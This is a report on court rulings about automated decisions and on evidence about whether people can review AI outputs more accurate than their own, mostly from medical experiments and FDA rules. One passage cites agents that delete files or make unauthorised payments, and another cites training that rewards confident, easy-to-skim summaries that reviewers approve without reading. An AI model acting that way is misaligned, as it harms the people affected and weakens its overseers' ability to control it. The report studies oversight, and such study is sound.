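The CJEU upheld the directive, which the digital rights network EDRi regretted in *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022). Passenger units could keep searching for suspects using criteria that people set and regularly revise. The court narrowed the system in other ways, for example by ruling out blanket checks on flights within the EU when there is no genuine terrorist threat.

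### France and algorithms that revise their own rules

The French Constitutional Council had set a similar limit four years earlier, in decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018. A new data protection law allowed public authorities to make decisions about individuals based solely on an algorithm. Its challengers argued that officials would give up their power to assess each person's situation. They also feared that self-learning software would end up applying rules that nobody could know in advance.

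The Council upheld the law. An algorithm that applies rules and criteria set beforehand, it reasoned, does not take over the government's power to make rules. It also pointed to three safeguards:

- The authority must state that it used an algorithm, and explain the algorithm's main features if the person asks.
- The person must be able to appeal to the administration, which cannot then rely on the algorithm alone.
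- The algorithm may not use sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

The duty to explain limits how an authority can use algorithms. The authority can't base a decision solely on an algorithm whose workings it can't disclose without revealing a protected secret. It must also understand and control the algorithm, including any changes to it, well enough to explain to the person in detail how the algorithm handled their case. The Council concluded that algorithms able to revise their own rules without the authority's control and validation cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

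An authority can avoid this last limit in two ways. It can have people validate any new rules the software proposes before they are used, or it can have an official make the decision with the software's help. The second option is not available under the CJEU's ruling on passenger data, because a person already reviews every hit in that system. The CJEU's exclusion is therefore the stricter of the two limits, although it covers a much smaller field.

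The duty to explain each decision in detail suggests that "validation" means more than confirming that the new version did well in tests, though the word could mean only that. A person cannot learn from a 98% accuracy rate why they lost their benefit. The Council was reviewing a law before it took effect, so it had no running system to stop. Its decision set conditions for the systems that authorities could use afterwards.

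### The teachers who could not check their scores

The clearest US ruling about verification is *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). A federal court in Texas considered EVAAS, a statistical model that the Houston school district had used to rate teachers between 2011 and 2015. The model compared the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. SAS, the company that owned the model, divided the result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, and used the resulting score to sort teachers into five bands. A teacher who scored −2.01 was rated "well below" standard and one who scored −1.99 only "below", although the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them.

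The district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and in three successive school years it "exited" 20.3%, 24.4% and 25.0% of them. SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get and still couldn't reproduce the scores.

Correcting a mistake was hard even when someone found one. The district told teachers it could not recalculate one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results. The court called this "house-of-cards fragility" and reasoned that a teacher would need the data behind all the scores to be sure their own was right.

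Texas law gave these teachers generous human review. They could have a representative, present evidence, cross-examine witnesses and put their case to a hearing examiner. The court held that they could still argue that this fell short of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure, because they had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were calculated correctly. It relied on *Banks*, a 1982 case in which a laboratory had destroyed the urine samples of two air traffic controllers dismissed over drug tests. The court in *Banks* held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves, and that cross-examining the laboratory's director was no substitute.

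This comes close to saying that review is meaningful only if someone can verify the output, but the court was concerned only with accuracy, meaning whether SAS had used the right data and run its own formula correctly. The teachers lost on the separate question of whether the score measured good teaching. Their own expert had accepted that there was "pretty good evidence" linking scores to teachers' effect on test results, and the court held that the Constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools" as long as they are rational. The teachers' claims that the system was too vague and denied equal protection also failed.

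A district could therefore meet the ruling with a model that nobody understands. If it released a neural network's code and all the pupils' data, an expert could rerun the program and confirm that a teacher's score was −2.01 without knowing why the model produced that score. The court objected to secrecy that prevented a recalculation. Its remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

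The ruling denied the district's request to defeat the due process claim without a trial, but it was not a final judgment, and the parties settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). The district had already dropped EVAAS in 2016. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the settlement in practice ended dismissals based on such scores in Houston, because the district had no contractor "willing or able" to meet the court's standard. Although this is the union's account, it shows how a duty to allow checking can end a use of software without forbidding it.

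### American courts that allowed similar tools

Other courts accepted models much like Houston's. The Houston opinion discusses three of these cases, and in each the teachers had argued that the rating method was irrational:

- In *Cook v. Bennett* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed Florida to rate teachers with a model based on tests that their own subjects or pupils were not part of. The method might even be a poor one, the court said, but a policymaker could rationally think it would improve teaching.
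- In *Wagner v. Haslam* (2015), a Tennessee court gave examples of what would be irrational, such as judging a teacher by whether the local baseball team had a winning season.
- In *Trout v. Knox County* (2016), another Tennessee court accepted results with a 68% confidence level, partly because a civil trial needs only 51%. The dispute was over bonuses, to which the teachers had no protected right.

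These rulings conflict with the Houston decision less than they seem to. They allowed governments to use an imprecise measure, and so did the Houston court. As the Houston court describes them, none decided whether a teacher facing dismissal must be able to check their own score.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge could consider a proprietary risk assessment at sentencing without violating due process, as long as the score was not the determining factor. This is hard to reconcile with the Houston case, because a prison sentence is at least as serious as losing a job and the secrecy was of the same general kind. The cases differ mostly in how much weight the score carried. Houston's lawyers also argued that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, but the court in that case didn't believe them, because the district had made low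 scores a ground for dismissal and set targets for removing the teachers who had them.

### When a score counts as the decision

The CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 of the GDPR, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, also depended on how much weight a score carried. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and supplies the score to banks. It could say that it had decided nothing because the bank granted or refused the loan, while the bank could say that its own staff had decided. If both were right, the person affected would have no automated decision to challenge.

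The CJEU closed this gap by looking at what happened in practice. The German court that referred the case found that a low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the judgment as quoted in Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Producing the score still counts as an automated decision if a bank employee signs the refusal.

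"Strongly" has no numerical threshold. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores is clearly covered, but one that refuses 60 after reading their files may not be. Verfassungsblog (2023) noted that the least clear part of the case had been whether a score was a decision at all.

SCHUFA did not have to stop scoring. The CJEU ruled that the score was subject to Article 22 and its exceptions, whether or not anyone could have checked it. As the law firm Michalsons explains, the CJEU then sent the case back to the court in Wiesbaden to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

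In September 2025, Austria's data protection authority stopped one use of a credit scoring system, but only for one complainant. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the consumer applied online for an energy contract. The supplier confirmed it, then rejected it about a minute later because of a score from the credit agency KSV1870. The authority found no human involvement in the rejection. It prohibited KSV1870 from calculating and passing on this person's scores for automated decisions unless the person consented.

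Article 22C doesn't cover a British official's decision if there was meaningful human involvement in it. For such decisions, Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, turns to the *Tameside* duty, an older public law rule that officials must make reasonable inquiries before they decide. That duty concerns what the official looked into, so it could apply even when the decision isn't solely automated.

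### What a firm has to explain

Once Article 22 applies, the person affected can ask how the system reached its result. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because an automated assessment found their credit standing too low. The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation that would let them "understand and challenge the automated decision" (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

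The firm must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", according to the judgment as quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A general description of credit scoring would not be enough. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough either, because few people could understand it. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* adds that the firm must account for any difference between the result it told the customer and the one its system produced.

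The CJEU left room for models that nobody can interpret. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, it might be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A firm can often work this out without understanding the model's internals, by changing one input at a time and running the model again. It could then tell a customer, for example, that they would have been accepted with two fewer missed payments. The customer can check whether they really missed those payments, but not whether the prediction was right.

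*Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) argues from SCHUFA and national case law that explainable AI is essential for meeting the transparency duties. If the term includes methods that probe a model from the outside, the duties are fairly easy to meet. A requirement that people be able to follow the model's internal reasoning would exclude many more systems, but the Dun & Bradstreet ruling does not seem to impose one.

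National courts are still deciding how far the duty to explain extends. Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled in August 2025 that KSV1870 must explain the scoring procedure it applied, and the Wiesbaden court has reached a similar result against SCHUFA, according to PPC Land's *German court says Schufa must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. At a hearing on 18 June 2026, however, judges at Germany's Federal Court of Justice indicated that they would probably overturn a broad ruling against SCHUFA from Dresden, ad-hoc-news reported. Their preliminary view was that the full right to information applies only to automated decision-making. A lender whose staff make the actual decision would then owe the applicant less of an explanation.

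### Symbolic review at Uber

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with a simpler case, in which several drivers lost their income from the Uber app after the company deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the drivers had no personal contact with Uber about the deactivations, and Uber told them the decision was final. Uber argued that the deactivations were not solely automated because employees had reviewed the software's findings.

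A lower court had accepted this. According to the barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the appeal court found that the review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", so the dismissals counted as solely automated. The court also rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

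People could have done the review in this case. A manager can ask a driver about a suspicious trip, compare the answer with the GPS record, and decide whether to believe the driver. Uber lost because it could not show that anyone had done this kind of review.

In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply in the cases of two drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023). *Uber's €825 Million GDPR Fine* (Duman, 2026) reports that Uber has since been fined that amount for deactivating drivers automatically without human review. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) also links the fine to Article 22. A fine of that size gives a firm good reason to pay for real reviewers, but does not require it to use weaker software.

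### Would a more accurate system have fared better?

If these rulings were about bad predictions, a better model would solve the problem. In most of them it wouldn't.

| Ruling | What it restricted | Would accuracy alone have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|
| *Ligue des droits humains* | Self-modification, and opacity that defeats review | No, though fewer false hits would make human review less critical |
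| French decision 2018-765 DC | Self-modification and secrecy, in fully automated decisions | No |
| Houston | Secrecy that prevented teachers from checking a calculation | Probably not |
| *Loomis* | Reliance on a risk score as the determining factor | No, the court allowed limited use of the score anyway |
| SCHUFA | Automated scoring outside the exceptions in Article 22 | No, and it could make Article 22 more likely to apply |
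| Dun & Bradstreet Austria | Failure to give a usable explanation | No |
| Uber | Missing procedure | No, but a real review would have |

Under SCHUFA, a more accurate score could bring a bank under Article 22 even if its staff work as carefully as before. A sensible bank will follow a more accurate score more often, and is therefore more likely to "draw strongly" on it.

Houston is the least certain "no" in the table. In a footnote, the court observed that most states have procedures to test and certify equipment such as breathalysers, but that this was not "(yet)" true of teacher ratings. A court might therefore put more trust in a model that had been well tested and independently certified. But drug testing was already routine when *Banks* was decided, and the controllers still won the right to a second test.

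A cap on opacity can still limit capability indirectly. Suppose a French benefits office can choose between a model it can explain, which is right in 85% of cases, and one it can't explain, which is right in 92%. To fully automate its decisions, it has to use the weaker model. The rule then leads to seven more wrong decisions in every hundred, though the office may be able to find and correct them because it can explain the model's decisions. If researchers learn to explain the stronger model, the rule will allow the office to use it, whereas a direct cap on capability would not loosen.

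## Can people check systems that are more accurate than they are?

People can sometimes improve the output of a system that is more accurate than they are, but on average in experiments they have made it worse. To improve it, a reviewer has to recognise enough of the system's mistakes while leaving nearly all of its correct outputs alone, and this gets harder as the system gets better.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

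Suppose a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of those errors, and wrongly overrides a share *f* of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors the reviewer leaves in, and the second is the errors they add. Review therefore lowers the error rate only if e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f.

Take a reviewer who corrects half of all errors and wrongly overrides only 1% of correct outputs. This is what they would do to 10,000 outputs from systems of different quality:

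| System's error rate | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 200 | 96 | 2.96% |
| 2% | 100 | 98 | 1.98% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 1.49% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 100 | 1.05% |

The reviewer is equally good in every row, but a better system leaves fewer errors to catch and slightly more correct outputs to wrongly override. The break-even error rate is f/(d + f), or just under 2% for this reviewer. To improve a system that errs once in 1,000 cases, a reviewer who catches half the errors would have to override fewer than one in 2,000 correct outputs.

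The formula does not include the reviewer's own accuracy. A doctor who always substitutes their own diagnosis replaces the system's error rate with theirs. But a doctor who would get only 70% of cases right unaided could still improve a system that is right 99% of the time by stepping in only when something is plainly wrong. If they corrected 10% of the system's errors and spoiled one in 2,000 of its correct outputs, the error rate would fall from 1% to about 0.95%. The accuracy gap alone is therefore not enough to support the cap argument.

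The model assumes that every output is either right or wrong, that the reviewer looks at all of them, and that *d* and *f* stay the same as the system improves. But reviewers may pay less attention when errors are rare, and the remaining errors may be the hardest to see. Spotting an error also isn't always enough to correct it. A doctor who rightly rejects one diagnosis may choose another that is also wrong.

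The answer can change when the system's errors and the reviewer's wrong overrides cause different amounts of harm. If correcting an error prevents *k* times as much harm as a wrong override causes, review is worthwhile when k·e·d is greater than (1 − e)·f. For the system with a 1% error rate in the table, *k* has to exceed a threshold just under 2. A reviewer who catches missed cancers, and whose own mistakes mostly lead to an unnecessary second scan, would probably meet that condition. The model leaves out the reviewer's time and any purpose of review other than accuracy, such as giving people someone with whom they can dispute a decision.

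### Experiments with earlier AI systems

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and in over 95% of the setups a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The paper reports differences in standard deviations so that experiments with different scoring can be compared.

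When people were better than the AI, people and AI together beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the two together did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One of the experiments tested different tasks with the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. If they corrected 30% of the AI's errors, for instance, they must have overturned about 17% of its correct answers to end up at 69%.

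Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. Results varied so widely between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular use, and many participants were students or online crowdworkers. People did much better with AI help than without it, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. That is a good reason to give people AI help, but it doesn't show that adding a person makes the AI's output more accurate.

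Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference. This is a problem for laws that rely on the overseer's understanding of the system. Explanations also helped little in a 2023 study in the medical journal JAMA. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, systematically biased AI predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points, and adding explanations only reduced the loss to about nine.

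Professional radiologists had similar trouble. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 of them to read chest X-rays. The radiologists saw an X-ray either alone or with the patient's clinical history, predictions from an AI model published in 2019, or both. Most of the conditions they assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers scored their answers against the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

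The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their estimates towards them, but did not perform better on average. The predictions improved their performance when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worsened it when the AI was uncertain. Paying the radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated those predictions as independent of what they had seen themselves. Suppose a radiologist suspects disease because of a faint shadow, and the AI then gives a 60% probability based on the same shadow. The radiologist becomes more confident, as if the AI had found separate evidence. The researchers conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually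 best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI help. A rule that a person must review every output would forbid giving cases to the AI alone.

In other experiments people have trusted the AI too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. The radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

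In the error model, if a system is wrong 30% of the time, as in this experiment, the inexperienced readers would raise the error rate to about 38%, and the very experienced readers would lower it to about 29%, a small improvement for the specialist time it takes. The researchers simulated the AI, and a hospital would be unlikely to keep a real tool that failed so often, so the exact numbers don't apply in practice. The experiment does show that correct suggestions at the start can be enough to make even experienced readers accept later ones that they should have questioned.

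### Physicians and language models

Language models have since widened the gap. In a randomised trial published in JAMA Network Open in 2024, Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4, then one of the best models, had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The model is now several generations old, but the trial was an early sign that physicians could gain little from using a system that diagnosed better than they did.

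In a study published in *Science* in April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues tested a later OpenAI model on written records from real emergency patients in Boston. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model matched and often outperformed doctors. At triage, when the least is known about a patient, the model gave an exact or close diagnosis in 67.1% of 76 cases, while a physician did so in 55.3%.

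The gap was much larger in Microsoft's October 2026 study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors, questioning a simulated patient, ordering tests and discussing the diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate on very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was 80% accurate and the physicians 47%.

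The cases were simulated, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish patient outcomes. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, points out that the comparison did not include the specialists or teams who normally handle such hard cases. He also reports that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. The gap may therefore grow with each new model, even if Microsoft changes nothing else.

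A physician who can solve 36% of these cases may still be able to review MAI-DxO, which solves 83%, because recognising a rare disease once someone has named it and listed the test results may be much easier than thinking of it. The published comparison scored the physicians only on their own diagnoses, so it doesn't show how well they could judge MAI-DxO's answers.

The system was also wrong in 17% of the hard cases, which left many errors to catch. By the formula, review would help if physicians overrode correct diagnoses at less than about a fifth of the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. On a routine task with a 1% error rate, they would have to override correct outputs at less than about a hundredth of the rate at which they corrected wrong ones. Review may therefore help more on hard cases, where the AI is much more accurate than physicians but still often wrong, than on easy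 ones, where it is rarely wrong.

Recent trials have tested whether physicians notice a language model's mistakes. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, describes one in which 44 physicians took 20 hours of training on how these models work and how to spot errors. They then diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. The newsletter concludes that such training doesn't prevent automation bias.

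*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained physicians, tested a different remedy. All the physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, and three of its six recommendations again contained serious planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). These physicians thus reviewed one AI system partly with the help of three others. The trial doesn't show how well they would have done if errors had appeared in one case out of a hundred instead of half.

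### Does relying on AI make reviewers worse?

A reviewer who is good enough today may not stay that way. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after four Polish centres introduced it to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of these colonoscopies in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

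The doctors may have come to depend on the AI to point out suspicious areas. But this was an observational study, so differences in the patients or the doctors' workload could also explain some of the fall. The study also measured how well doctors worked without AI, not how well they noticed its mistakes, which is what a reviewer needs to do. The two skills probably overlap a good deal in colonoscopy, where checking means looking for the same growths. They need not overlap in tasks like factoring, where checking an answer is much easier than finding it.

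Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue more broadly in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say that AI agents take away the practice people need to keep their judgement, while people must approve a stream of actions too long and fast to follow. Tired users begin to approve actions without paying attention. Experienced programmers, for example, trust an agent's plan to show what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests.

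Developers may also create a feedback loop if they treat approvals as a sign of success in training. This would reward systems for producing confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then look less closely, making their approvals an even worse guide to quality.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on research into aviation, office software and essay writing, and on programmers' accounts of their own experience. This evidence makes it plausible that people who oversee agents will lose skill, but it doesn't measure how many errors a group of overseers catches over a year. They also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way.

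The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that better AI weakens oversight, because people hand over more of the work and get less practice. It proposes that reviewers regularly work without the system, as pilots must fly without autopilot. In the error model, lost skill would lower *d*. If the reviewer in the table corrected only 40% of errors instead of 50%, the break-even error rate would rise from about 2.0% to 2.4%, a fairly small change compared with the effect of improving the system itself. So even if a firm's reviewers kept their skills, they could start to do more harm than good after an upgrade.

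### Where a less accurate reviewer still helps

The case for human review is strongest when the reviewer has information the system lacks. In the radiology experiment, clinical history, which the AI didn't have, improved the radiologists' performance. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that someone who perfectly combined the radiologists' judgement with the AI's would be more accurate than 86% of the participants, compared with 78% for the AI alone. This advantage lasts only as long as the system lacks the information. A hospital might give a newer model the whole patient record, but it may be harder to give it what a doctor learned from talking to the patient.

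In a 2023 crossover study by Wang and colleagues, 40 clinicians each read 200 knee MRIs for a torn ligament, once with AI help and once without. Clinicians did much better than the AI alone, but Bauer cites the study as an example of overseers failing to resist automation bias. Bauer points out that 45.5% of the mistakes they made with the AI were due to automation bias, meaning that a clinician who had been right without the AI followed it to a wrong answer.

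That figure doesn't show how few mistakes remained. The AI alone was right in about 91% of readings and the clinicians alone in 87.2%, but the clinicians with AI help were right in 96.4%. With that help, they avoided about two-thirds of the AI's errors and erred on fewer than 1% of the readings it got right. Reviewers who maintained those rates would improve on the accuracy of any system that was wrong more than about 1% of the time.

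The clinicians could also see the patient's history and physical examination, while the AI worked only from the scan. The screen showed how reliable each AI reading was likely to be, and the researchers had warned the clinicians about the AI's weaknesses. Even clinicians without specialist training in sports medicine, who were right 79.0% of the time alone, reached 95.5% with the AI's help. This was a laboratory test of a single diagnosis, but it shows that a less accurate person can improve a more accurate system.

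The person may also affect accuracy before there is any output to review. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients by ultrasound. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who held the probe, though these figures are rough because there were only five patients. Somebody who checks only the finished image might not realise that the operator had missed the best view. The experiment also found that seeing the AI's advice didn't make the operators' own biopsy recommendations more accurate.

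Reviewers' effort matters outside medicine too. In *Check the box!*, a 2023 experiment on AI-based preselection of job applicants, the quality of people's decisions depended on how intensively they verified the AI's output. Reviewers who rubber-stamp outputs may therefore be capable of better decisions than their record suggests.

Most of these experiments count every error equally, so they may undervalue a reviewer who catches only the glaring ones. Suppose software reads a scan filed under the wrong name. A doctor who knows the patient had a kidney removed will notice if the report describes two healthy kidneys, even if the software is better at reading scans. A single error like this can be disastrous, but such errors may be too rare to change the overall accuracy much.

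AI agents can fail in a similar way. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that delete files or make unauthorised payments. A person may not need to be a better programmer than the agent to object to deleting a customer database. Mitchell and colleagues suggest requiring explicit verification before an agent takes a consequential step. This will work better if these requests are rare, because someone who has approved 200 harmless steps may approve the next one without reading it.

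### Testing whether oversight works

Whether a particular reviewer helps depends on *d* and *f*, and firms rarely know either. The laws don't set a minimum for them, so a regulator would first have to decide what to measure. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of approaches from checklists to experiments. A checklist might confirm that the overseer has had training and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but a reviewer could pass every item and never catch an error. An experiment would record whether overseers detect and correct bad outputs while monitoring the system for a set period. That is much better evidence, but firms would need people who can design such experiments, and might have to repeat the tests when they update the system or change staff.

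Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, firms could claim that almost any arrangement complies. Uncertainty may also discourage small firms from using AI at all, since they can't afford a compliance department. The requirement would then limit deployment because firms don't know how to prove their review works, whether or not it does.

It is hard to judge a reviewer's ability from ordinary records. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, more than a third of batches of 100 outputs contain no errors. For such a batch, a perfect reviewer and one who approves everything without looking would leave the same record. A low override rate could mean that the system is good or that the reviewer has stopped trying. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision, so that a hospital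 can count both the corrections and the cases where the AI misled the clinician. This only works if clinicians record their initial decision before they see the AI's result, which takes up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

Estimating *d* to within ten percentage points takes about 100 known errors. With a 1% error rate, a firm would have to examine roughly 10,000 outputs to find that many. It could instead plant 100 errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, among the real outputs and count how many the reviewer misses. The firm must keep the planted errors from taking effect. If they are cruder than the system's real mistakes, the test will overstate how well the reviewer catches those mistakes. Planting many at once also makes errors more common, and reviewers who notice this may pay more attention than usual. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace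 surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes.

Measuring *f* is harder, because the firm needs outputs it knows are correct. About 1,500 of them would be enough to estimate a 1% rate to within half a percentage point. In the knee study, surgery later confirmed some patients' diagnoses, and a panel of specialists judged the rest. A bank gets no such confirmation of an individual credit score. It could plant an obvious mistake, such as a score based on someone else's income, and see whether its staff notice. But when staff override an ordinary score, the bank usually can't tell whether they were right to do so.

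## What has medicine done with outputs that doctors cannot check?

American law allows medical software whose recommendations doctors cannot check, but classes it as a medical device. The manufacturer must therefore normally satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices and medicines, before selling it. The best evidence that the software works comes from testing it on cases with known answers.

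### The exemption for software that doctors can review

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device. The rule is section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *General provisions respecting control of devices intended for human use*. Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

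- It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as an electrocardiogram.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's history or a clinical guideline.
- It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software when they diagnose or treat someone.

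Criterion 4 is the closest US law comes to a verifiability test, but it covers the basis for a recommendation, not whether the recommendation is right. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on the exemption, recommends that developers identify the data the software uses, describe in plain language how they built and tested it, and report the results of clinical studies. It also recommends that the software flag missing or unexpected data for the patient. Much of this is process validation, which helps a doctor judge how far to trust the software in general but not whether it is right about a particular patient.

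The guidance describes two nearly identical products. One program ranks approved chemotherapy drugs by searching a database of clinical studies. It can be exempt because the doctor can open the full reports and see which studies best match the patient. The other ranks depression treatments in the same way but doesn't provide the full reports or identify the closest studies, so it is a device. The developer could qualify for the exemption by supplying the missing material, without making the rankings more accurate.

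The doctor also needs time to review the basis for a prediction. Under the guidance, the FDA does not intend to regulate a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it fails Criterion 4. An official explained in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a town hall meeting, that the doctor would not have enough time to consider the basis for the prediction, but added that not every 24-hour prediction fails.

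Developers don't routinely have to show that doctors catch the software's errors. According to the guidance, some may need to test whether their design allows independent review. The official was asked at the town hall what such a test should look like and had no specific recommendations.

### What changed in January 2026

The FDA's 2022 guidance made the exemption much narrower than in the agency's 2019 draft, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance*. JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* explains that software failed Criterion 3 if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or if it supported urgent decisions. A program could therefore be exempt if it listed three possible diagnoses, but not if it gave only the correct one. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software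 Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, thought some of the agency's conditions had no basis in the statute.

The FDA replaced this guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a minor correction on 29 January. It did not ask for public comment before replacing the guidance, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to cut unnecessary regulation.

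The main change is that the FDA no longer intends to enforce the device rules for software that gives a single answer, if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Such software still fails Criterion 3. The new policy also covers many single risk scores. The FDA also moved urgency from Criterion 3 to Criterion 4, so urgency now counts against software only because it leaves the doctor too little time for review. The FDA kept the requirement that doctors be able to review the basis for the software's output.

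The FDA official at the town hall said that a language model may meet Criterion 4 if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations. A model could do this by citing a guideline and the test results that match it. A doctor can check that the guideline exists and applies, but the model may have reached its answer another way and found the citation afterwards.

To qualify for the exemption, developers must let doctors review the basis for their software's recommendations. Otherwise, they have to go through device regulation, which is more demanding on some routes than others. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, often without a new trial. A new type of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo classification, and the riskiest devices need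 full premarket approval.

Software that analyses images or electrocardiograms fails Criterion 1 however well the developer explains it, so each of the following three systems would be a device even if doctors could check its output.

### An eye diagnosis without an eye doctor

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system it allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result. It screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. Few primary care doctors could check the software's result by looking at the photographs.

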